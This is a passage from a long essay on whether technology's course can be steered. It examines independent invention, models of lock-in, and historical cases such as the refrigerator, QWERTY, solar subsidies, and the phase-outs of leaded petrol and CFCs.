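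Aluminium is a clearer case of independent invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt it. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through the liquid to separate the metal. Chemists had been making aluminium since the 1820s, but their methods were expensive, and by the 1880s improved generators had made large currents much cheaper. The two processes were nearly identical because there were so few suitable solvents. Water does not work because the current splits the water instead, and few other substances dissolve the oxide at a temperature a furnace can easily sustain.

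Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, filed a patent for a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry was not interested, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the renewal fee. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, started later but won the backing of the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Both men had engines running on test benches in 1937. Heinkel's jet aircraft flew in 1939, and a British one with Whittle's engine flew in 1941. Whittle's patent was public, so the two projects may not have been completely independent.

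(Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom* reports that Potter thinks the jet engine had to wait for better compressors and heat-resistant steels. These limits explain why nobody built a practical one in 1900, but not why anybody paid for one in the 1930s. Both inventors needed backers who wanted faster aircraft, and government money became plentiful only as the two countries prepared for war.

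### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that researchers would often make the same discovery independently even if they chose their problems at random. He compared them to a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree, where each apple is a possible discovery and every attempt succeeds. Several men reach for the same apple in some cases, while other apples are left untouched.

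The number of hands on each apple follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If there are m attempts per discovery on average, the probability that a given discovery receives exactly k attempts is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). When m is 1, the probability of no attempts is 1/e, or about 37%. The probability of exactly one attempt is also about 37%, which leaves about 26% for two or more.

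In Price's model, 63% of possible discoveries get made, and 26% get made more than once, so multiples are about 42% of the discoveries made. A historian who looks only at completed discoveries would see many multiples and might well conclude that nothing could have been missed, although more than a third of the possible discoveries were. Price compared the model with Merton's cases, which included 179 double and 51 triple discoveries. The model gives 184 and 61.

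The result depends heavily on the average number of attempts:

| Average attempts per discovery | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Price's model assumes that inventors choose problems at random, but they crowd around the problems that look most rewarding. They also often stop when somebody else publishes, so the multiples that historians find understate the number of people who were trying. For these reasons, the model does not show that a third of important inventions are missed, but it does show that multiples can be common even when many inventions are missed. Common multiples therefore cannot by themselves prove that an invention was inevitable.

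A discovery missed in one decade can still be made later. If another thousand men come to the tree each decade, an apple has only about a 5% chance of staying unpicked for three decades. But people can change how many come. Suppose a ban or a loss of funding cut the average number of attempts at each discovery from 1 per decade to 0.1. The cut would delay discoveries for a long time, though it would not prevent them. About 90% would still be unmade after the first decade, and it would take a century for that share to fall to 37%.

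### How common rediscovery is

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of inventions made independently more than once show only that this can happen, because the lists don't come from a complete population of ideas. Studies that come closer to a complete count find much lower rates than the lists suggest. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, this implies a rate of about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, found that 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. For American patents the figure was about 0.02%, based on formal disputes over who had invented first.

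Clancy uses these figures to estimate whether someone else would make a discovery if its original discoverer dropped out. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody makes it within twenty years. He thinks most papers and patents would have no replacement for at least that long.

But most papers and patents matter very little. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted nearly fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, there is a 12% chance that nobody will have discovered it after twenty years. Clancy concludes that the major advances in science and technology would still happen without particular people, but that the minor ones would not.

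Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had more than one plausibly independent effort behind them, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. He counted generously, including, for example, a 1926 patent for something like a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. But he left out copies such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Even the stricter measure of 38% is far above Clancy's rates, and it barely varied between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

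Both sets of figures can be right, because they describe different inventions. The important ones matter more to a pessimist. A better weapon or a cheaper fuel has obvious buyers, so many people will look for it. The invention claim is weaker for ideas whose importance nobody sees in advance, because few people look for them. Potter found little sign that such ideas have fewer inventors, but he did not separate them from the rest and calls his evidence weak.

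### Societies that developed apart

Price's model and the patent counts concern people who share journals, schools and customers. A better test of necessity is to separate two groups and see whether they still invent the same things. The First World War briefly separated scientists on the two sides. Clancy describes a study in which citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year until the fighting ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and after the Iron Curtain fell he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

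The Americas and the Old World were separated for more than ten thousand years. People on both sides developed farming, cities, monumental buildings and states with officials, and people in Mexico and Central America invented writing. This convergence supports the idea that some broad solutions are easy to find, but the differences are also large. The Incas ran an empire without writing and kept records on knotted cords. Wheeled transport appeared in Mesopotamia by about 3500 BC, but *Two questions about human history* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) notes that only one American civilisation had the wheel. The exception was in Mexico, where people made small wheeled figures of animals but apparently no carts.

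Mexicans had therefore invented the wheel without using it for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull a cart, but this doesn't explain why they had no wheelbarrows. Kelly allows for such cases on his blog, The Technium, where he says that every invention is inevitable in the trivial sense that somebody will eventually build a prototype, but that few will spread widely.

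Similarities within the Old World are weaker evidence, because people there could copy each other. Longrich (2021) traces the bow from southern Africa, where the oldest arrowheads are more than 70,000 years old, to South Asia, Europe and finally the Americas. If he is right, the bow may have been invented only once, even though hunters on several continents relied on it. Aboriginal Australians, who were largely isolated from the rest of the world for about 50,000 years, did not adopt it.

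In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas argues that nobody has found a good rule for excluding such societies as too unlike ours to count. If a civilisation is defined as a society that built roads and monuments, then all civilisations built them by definition. A rule based on lasting art favours people who worked in stone over those like the Kushans, whose wooden towers in what is now Peshawar were at least 400 feet high but burned down. Counting only humane societies would exclude many states whose technology plainly matters, and counting only resilient ones would exclude the Bronze Age kingdoms that fell to less developed attackers.

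Maas takes more seriously the view that only the technologies that led to the industrial revolution are relevant. But historians disagree about whether that revolution depended on coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement, so they cannot agree on which earlier technologies led to it. He concludes that people should include premodern cases and weigh each one, though he grants that we can probably learn more from recent societies.

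He is right that leaving out every awkward case would make determinism impossible to refute. It is harder to say how much weight the premodern cases deserve. In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts as an "economic force field" which makes the path of technical change more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. The American evidence is compatible with this, since it shows only that large societies can function with very different sets of tools. But the Incas lacked wheeled transport only until the Spanish arrived, and no major economy today is isolated as they were.

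### Inventions that came late

Even within connected societies, people sometimes overlooked inventions for a long time. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, through the loom by hand, and wide cloth needed two people. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which one weaver could jerk from side to side with a cord. The historian Anton Howes has pointed out that Kay needed little more than wood and string, and that people had been weaving for thousands of years.

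Crawford (2022) suggests that a delay needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and had a market. The flying shuttle seems to meet both conditions, since cloth was among the most widely traded goods in Europe. Perhaps an earlier weaver built one and nobody recorded it. Otherwise, it seems that for centuries an obvious need and adequate tools were not enough to lead anyone to invent it.

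Potter tried to find out how typical this is by asking the AI model Claude how early each of 166 major inventions could have appeared. By its estimates, 30 came more than a century after they were first plausible, but 29 of those date from before 1900. All 60 inventions made since 1900 came within fifty years of the date when Claude judged them straightforward. These are a language model's guesses, made with knowledge of how things turned out, and Potter treats them with caution. The list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it omits any delay that has not yet ended. Still, the trend towards shorter delays is what one would expect in a world with many more engineers, and it favours the pessimist's view.

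### Replacing an inventor and replacing a cause

When several people independently invent the same thing, it is good evidence that single inventors are replaceable, at least when many people can see that the invention would be profitable. A scientist who refuses to work on a dangerous project should not expect that refusal to prevent it. But if Gray had taken Bell's place as inventor of the telephone, he would have had the same telegraph industry, patent law and electrical knowledge around him, so their case does not show what would have happened without these things. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says that nearly all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors, and attributes this partly to changes in market demand and to new or cheaper materials. Governments can change demand through what they buy, tax and prohibit.

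Backers, like inventors, can be replaceable. The Air Ministry turned down Whittle's jet engine, but Heinkel paid to develop another. When several governments or firms want the same technology, and one declines to fund it, another can take its place. The argument from independent invention is therefore strongest for technologies that many rivals would each pay to develop, and much weaker for those that only a few could afford, because those few might agree not to develop them.

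## Bicycles, refrigerators and solar panels: how designs are chosen

Even if somebody is bound to invent a machine for a given job, several designs can often do that job. According to Ellul's theory of automatism, people had no choice between them once they had measured how efficient each one was. Sociologists, historians and economists have since studied how particular designs won and found that these measurements often had less influence than he supposed.

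### The bicycle

In the 1870s keen British cyclists rode the penny-farthing, or Ordinary. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn. But the rider sat high above that wheel, and a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars. The modern design, with two equal wheels and a chain driving the rear one, now looks like an obvious improvement that engineers were slow to find.

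Pinch and Bijker rejected this kind of explanation in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). David Bloor had proposed that sociologists explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and Pinch and Bijker wanted to explain successful and failed machines the same way. On this approach, a historian can't say the modern bicycle won because it worked better, since people at the time disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

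Pinch and Bijker's method, known as the social construction of technology, starts by identifying the relevant social groups, which are sets of people who see a machine the same way. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle makers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. Pinch and Bijker call the disagreement between such groups about the same object interpretive flexibility. Athletic young men liked the Ordinary partly because it was dangerous and let them show off, while a woman in a long skirt could hardly ride it.

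Closure is when the groups stop arguing and accept one design. Sometimes makers achieve it by persuading people that a problem has gone away, for example by advertising a high-wheeled bicycle as safe. At other times a design wins because it solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. John Boyd Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Many people thought it ugly, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, but they adopted the tyre for its speed after riders using it began to win races. By 1898, according to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

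The tyre's history partly supports Ellul. Once cyclists agreed to judge tyres by speed, races quickly settled which tyre was better. But the races could not establish that speed mattered more than comfort or looks. Automatism seems to describe the last stage of such disputes, after people have agreed on a purpose. The modern bicycle was also safer, faster and more comfortable than the Ordinary, so it would probably have won under most of the available standards. A case in which different standards continued to favour different machines would be stronger evidence against Ellul.

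Critics of the method think it neglects power. *The Social Construction of Technology* draws on organisational sociology and political economy to add the structures that shape what groups can do, and *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether the method can deal with conflict between groups. Langdon Winner objected that it overlooks people who have no say in a design but have to live with the results. This matters for the steering claim because everyone who took part in a dispute over a design can be satisfied with the outcome while the harm falls on other people.

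### The refrigerator

In the 1920s Americans could buy two kinds of refrigerator. Both cooled food by letting a liquid evaporate inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, but they turned the vapour back into liquid in different ways. The electric refrigerator used a motor to compress the vapour. The gas refrigerator used a small flame to drive ammonia vapour out of a solution in water. The ammonia then condensed, evaporated in the cabinet and dissolved in the water again. The gas machine had no motor or pump, so it made no noise and had little that could wear out. The manufacturer Servel (1948) advertised in a brochure that its machine "stays silent, lasts longer because it freezes with no moving parts".

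In 1985 the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why electric refrigerators, which hum, had beaten silent gas ones. Boing Boing's *How the refrigerator got its hum* (2012) summarises her article. Much of her answer concerned the companies involved. General Electric had close ties to the power companies, which gained a steady customer with every sale because a refrigerator uses electricity day and night. General Electric and General Motors spent large sums developing and advertising electric models. Servel, the main American maker of gas refrigerators, was much smaller, though it carried on until 1957.

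Other accounts emphasize different causes. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) credits the power industry's influence over consumers, whereas the National Park Service says that consumers had lost interest in gas appliances and were turning to all-electric kitchens. Both may be right, since the electrical industry had spent decades promoting such kitchens. The gas machine could also give off carbon monoxide if its burner was dirty, and American safety officials later linked old Servels to several deaths. Nobody knows which machine would have been better if both had received equal investment.

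But the case against automatism needs only that the large manufacturers had a reason to back the electric refrigerator that had nothing to do with how well it kept food cold, even if the gas refrigerator was no better. For a company that sold generating equipment, a refrigerator's constant use of electricity was an advantage. Ellul could reply that these firms were choosing the most efficient way to make money. That is probably true, but then which machine was "most efficient" depended on who was paying for its development. Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012) quotes what a journalist took to be Cowan's key point, that the world is full of machines that worked well but that nobody uses today.

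### How a small early lead can decide

The refrigerator makers had deliberate strategies, but a design can also win by luck. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Arthur (1983), models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Makers learn from experience and mechanics become familiar with the machine, so each sale makes the next one easier.

Suppose that two engines, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer's favourite is worth 10 points to them and the other engine is worth 7.5, and every earlier sale of an engine adds 1 point to its value. The first buyer takes their favourite. But once A is three sales ahead, even a buyer who prefers B will choose A, because A's lead adds 3 points and their preference for B is worth only 2.5. After that everybody buys A,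 because each sale increases its lead.

Until one engine is three ahead, each sale is equally likely to go either way. If A leads by d sales, its chance of winning is therefore (d + 3)/6:

| A's lead | Chance that A takes the whole market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 100% |

On average, the winner is decided after nine sales. Someone who knew exactly what buyers wanted and what each engine could do still could not predict the winner without knowing the order of the first few buyers.

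Neither engine in this example is better overall, but a worse technology can also win. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives an example in which the first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from one technology and 4 from its rival. The rival improves faster and would be the better choice if more than thirty people adopted it. But nobody wants to be the first to accept 4, so everyone chooses the technology that starts at 10.

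Arthur's model contradicts Ellul's claim that the most efficient method selects itself, but it also supports the steering claim. In the two-engine example, when A leads by three, a subsidy of just over half a point on B is enough to win back a buyer who prefers B. When A leads by a thousand, the subsidy must exceed 997.5 points. Arthur concluded that small subsidies do nothing for a technology that has fallen far behind, and that large ones may drive out the leader instead of restoring a balance.

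These results depend on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If the benefits level off, both technologies may survive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. Arthur therefore expected it to share the market with other sources.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to prevent this, and mechanics at Remington, which took over manufacture in 1873, finished the layout.

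The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival typewriters had no bars to jam. Some of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Late in the 1880s, typists began to learn touch typing on Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so by about 1905 even the makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY.

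David argued that the market had settled on "the *wrong* system", citing the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He reported that in US Navy experiments, retraining typists to use it had paid for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) adds that production reportedly rose by about 74% in the Navy test, and that Dvorak was a Navy efficiency expert at the time. In 1956, after planning its own experiment, the federal government decided to keep QWERTY.

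Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They objected that the Navy had compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress in different ways. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes that the layout was an accident and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems their first users faced.

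The critics have the stronger argument. QWERTY shows that people will keep a standard because everyone else uses it, but the loss is only a few per cent of typing speed, which may not justify retraining. So QWERTY isn't good evidence that markets get stuck with designs much worse than the alternatives.

In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis objected more generally that lock-in is a market failure only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that another option was better and could feasibly have brought it about. In Arthur's example, buyers who knew all the payoffs and expected many others to join them would choose the better technology from the start. If only one investor knew, that investor could acquire the rights to that technology, pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

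Their historical example is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. JVC's rival format, VHS, used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, they could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Buyers cared about playing time, and within months the VHS machines were outselling Betamax despite Sony's early lead.

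This is a good reason to doubt that chance often leaves buyers with bad products. It applies less well to harmful technologies, because an investor can charge users for a better machine but can't easily charge strangers for cleaner air. When harm falls on outsiders, nobody earns the reward that is supposed to end the lock-in unless a government provides it. Liebowitz and Margolis also don't count a mistake as inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time. That may be fair to the people who made the choice, but it doesn't reduce the harm.

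### Systems that harden with age

Thomas Hughes based his idea of technological momentum on larger systems than keyboards, such as electric power networks and chemical industries. The inertia of these systems comes from machines, companies, laws, university courses and people who have spent their careers learning one kind of work.

One of his examples was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to run reactions at very high pressure to make ammonia. After the war the company had expensive plants and many people with this rare skill, so it looked for other uses for them. It made methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s the synthetic petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, turned to the new Nazi government. In December 1933 the government agreed to guarantee a price for the fuel.

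Momentum explains why a system's owners keep looking for ways to preserve it, but not why they succeed. IG Farben also needed a government that wanted its own fuel supply, for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. Hughes himself thought that people could change the course of a mature system by putting pressure on many parts of it at once. He cited the American car industry, which changed its products after the oil embargo of 1973 and new federal rules on pollution and fuel economy.

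Pessimists are therefore right that large systems become harder to change. But Hughes gives no way to measure momentum in advance, and it would be circular to infer momentum from a failed reform and then use it to explain the failure.

### Changing what inventors work on

Economists who study directed technical change ask what makes inventors work on one kind of technology and not another. Daron Acemoglu argued that inventors respond to profit, which depends on the price of what an invention helps to produce and on the size of its market. In 2012 he and three colleagues applied this to pollution. In their model, dirty technology starts out ahead, so improving it is more profitable for researchers and the gap widens. A tax on pollution and a subsidy for clean research can reverse this. If clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes, the government can eventually withdraw its support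 because clean research will have become more profitable. The change costs more the longer the government waits to start.

Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, tested this idea on the car industry. They sorted several decades of patents from firms across 80 countries into "clean" inventions, such as electric and hybrid cars, and "dirty" ones for combustion engines. Fuel prices and taxes vary between countries, and carmakers rely on different markets, so the firms faced different prices in the same year. This allowed the researchers to see whether firms changed their research when fuel became more expensive in their main markets.

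Firms that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. In the main estimate, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents. The study also found path dependence, since firms that had worked on combustion engines tended to go on doing so. These figures do not measure how many clean cars reached the road or how much pollution changed. But they are strong evidence against the idea that research follows its own course, because a tax on petrol can change what engineers try to invent.

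### Solar power

Solar power is the largest test of whether governments can push a technology ahead of its competitors. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for years the cells were so expensive that satellites were one of their few uses. Panels cost more than $100 per watt in today's money in the mid-1970s, but by 2024 the price had fallen below 30 cents.

Governments paid for much of the early market. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. A German law of 2000 made grid operators buy solar electricity for twenty years at a fixed price well above that of other power. Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet the resulting demand, and China now makes most of the world's panels. The price of panels fell by 97% between 1980 and 2012, and Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimated that policies to enlarge the market accounted for about 60% of the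 fall. Such estimates involve guesses about what firms would have done without support, but it's hard to see who would have bought panels on that scale when they cost so much more than the alternatives.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025) put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down from 41.7 cents in 2010. Solar produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Subsidies don't always lower costs. Nuclear power became more expensive in several countries despite decades of state support. Solar panels are small, standard products that factories make by the million, which gave their makers many chances to improve.

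Cheap solar power has not yet brought down global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, as it was meant to. They were still at a record high in 2024 because demand for energy had also grown. Governments changed which technology became cheap, but so far they have only limited the harm from the older ones.

### Whether these are only details

A pessimist could accept all of this and say that it concerns only details, since people got bicycles, cold food and electricity in any case. Barnett and colleagues might say that the stream took a slightly different route to the same valley. This is a fair defence of the claims about invention and adoption.

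The steering claim is different, because harm often depends on the details of a design. A modern bicycle is much less likely than the Ordinary to throw its rider over the handlebars. Servel's refrigerators used ammonia, while electric ones came to rely on chemicals that were later found to damage the ozone layer. A coal plant causes roughly twenty times as much greenhouse gas per kilowatt-hour as a solar plant, even counting the emissions from making the panels.

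It is also unclear where the details end and the broad path begins. If the broad path is "people will use more energy", then replacing every coal plant in the world would be a detail. Anyone can protect the thesis by describing the path more vaguely after each successful change, but the thesis then predicts very little about what will hurt people.

The objection is stronger when a technology's harm can't be separated from its use. Engineers can make a refrigerator that keeps food cold without a particular chemical, but a bomb has to be destructive to be useful to an army. For weapons, a choice between designs may therefore offer little protection.

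## Leaded petrol and CFCs: withdrawing harmful products

The steering claim should be strongest once a harmful product is used everywhere and large companies depend on selling it. Both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled most refrigerators and drove most spray cans, reached that point. Both came from the work of Thomas Midgley, an American chemist at General Motors, and governments have since removed nearly all of both. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs about two decades after the first serious warning. Removing leaded petrol took seventy years in the United States and nearly a century worldwide. The UN Environment Programme led the last stage of that effort, and its *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the end to July 2021, when filling stations in Algeria stopped selling the fuel.

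### How lead got into petrol

In early 1920s engines, some of the fuel tended to explode before the flame reached it. This "knock" could damage an engine and kept manufacturers from building more powerful ones. In December 1921 Midgley's team found that tetraethyl lead prevented knock at a dose of roughly one part in a thousand. General Motors put leaded petrol on sale in 1923 and soon formed a company with Standard Oil of New Jersey to market the additive. They called it Ethyl and kept the word "lead" out of the advertising.

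Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. Deaths at other plants brought the total to at least fifteen. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925.

That month the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, held a one-day conference on the additive. An industry executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on poisonous gases, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which examined 252 men over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned, however, that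 longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for further research at public expense. The government never paid for that research, and sales resumed in 1926.

There were other ways to stop knock. Midgley himself drove a car to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol containing 30% alcohol. Several European countries sold alcohol blends between the wars, and Sun Oil and Amoco both sold unleaded high-octane petrol in the United States for years. But refiners needed much more alcohol than lead to stop knock, and lead added only about a cent to the price of a gallon. General Motors could also patent leaded petrol, whereas any farmer could distil alcohol. Ellul might see automatism here, since lead was the most efficient additive by cost per gallon, though that measure excluded the harm to everyone who breathed the exhaust.

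### Forty years of industry research

For the next four decades, most of the research on lead and health came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical adviser. The companies that made and sold the additive paid for his laboratory. Kehoe held that they should be free to sell it until somebody proved that it did harm, but hardly anyone else had the money to look for that proof.

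He also made a mistake that his critics were slow to catch. He found lead in people who had little contact with cars, including villagers in Mexico, and concluded that the body naturally takes in some lead and gets rid of it. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. He thought nobody came to harm below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, whereas American health officials now follow up any child with 3.5 or more.

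Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring tiny traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the surrounding air kept contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory, which let him measure lead far more accurately than other researchers could. He then found much more lead near the surface of the sea than in deep water, which suggested that it had arrived recently. In 1965 he argued that Americans typically had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and that Kehoe had therefore mistaken a common level for a natural one. Greenland ice later supported his argument. Ice from 1965 contained over 200 times as much lead as ice from 800 BC, and the steepest rise came after 1940.

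Patterson lost research funding after he published his views, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

This history fits Bimber's normative sense of determinism better than his unintended-consequences sense. Henderson had foreseen the harm fairly accurately, and the people who decided to keep selling leaded petrol did not have to answer to those it would hurt.

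### Taking the lead out

The American phase-down began for two reasons. One was the catalytic converter, which carmakers adopted to meet the emission limits that Congress set in 1970. A converter can remove up to 95% of common pollutants from exhaust, according to UNEP, but lead ruins the catalyst. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from 1974. The other reason was health. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in leaded petrol. Ethyl and other companies sued, but in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm, which reversed the rule that Kehoe had defended for decades.

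A national health survey happened to be measuring lead in Americans' blood while the change took place. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, and the average level of lead in blood fell by 37%. The two fell closely together, which convinced many officials that petrol was a major source. In 1985 and 1986 the EPA cut the permitted amount from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1. By about 1990 the average blood lead level was 78% lower than in the late 1970s. Petrol does not account for all of this fall, because food canners had also given up lead solder by then.

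Ellul might reply that lead was removed from petrol because it interfered with another technique, the catalytic converter. That is true of the mid-1970s, and it probably sped up the change. But carmakers adopted the converter because of a political decision they had opposed, and the cuts in lead in the 1980s were based on evidence about health. The fall in Americans' blood lead levels is hard to reconcile with Ellul's claim that states achieve nothing when they intervene for non-technical reasons.

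Other countries followed at very different speeds. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that China and India had already stopped using leaded petrol when UNEP began its campaign in 2002. Innospec, the last large maker of the lead additive, later pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia to keep buying it. Small piston-engined aircraft in many countries still burn leaded fuel.

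UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. These figures are relative to a world in which every country had kept using leaded petrol, so only a small part of the benefit came from Algeria's decision in 2021. They closely match a 2011 estimate by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, who extrapolated to the whole world and counted crimes avoided, although researchers still dispute how much lead affects crime. The total could easily be wrong by a large factor. In a narrower estimate, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) found that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and by nearly six points for those born in the late 1960s.

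### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs were introduced to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators of the 1920s often contained ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of methyl chloride had killed people in their homes. Midgley and his colleagues looked for a coolant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated one to an audience of chemists by inhaling it and blowing out a candle. Nobody at the time had reason to worry that CFCs would harm the upper atmosphere.

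In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

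This was still a hypothesis, as manufacturers insisted, but many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs. The US government banned most of these sprays in 1978, though other uses of CFCs kept growing.

In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley was thinning sharply every spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) shows the lowest reading falling from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Dobson units measure how much ozone lies overhead. Molina and Rowland had not predicted a hole over Antarctica. Researchers later worked out that clouds in the very cold polar stratosphere help chlorine destroy ozone there much faster than elsewhere.

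Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. At first it required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it to a full phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones, with small exemptions. They later set limits on other ozone-depleting chemicals. By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5% of such substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

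### Cheating and loopholes

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached foam makers in China, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Air samples from South Korea and Japan then showed that eastern China accounted for roughly half of the rise. The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

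The treaty worked well here partly because instruments were downwind of the factories. Large parts of the world have no such instruments, and in November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations. The members are also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for.

The treaty also does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that more is escaping, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years if nothing changes. Governments discussed these chemicals in 2025 and postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

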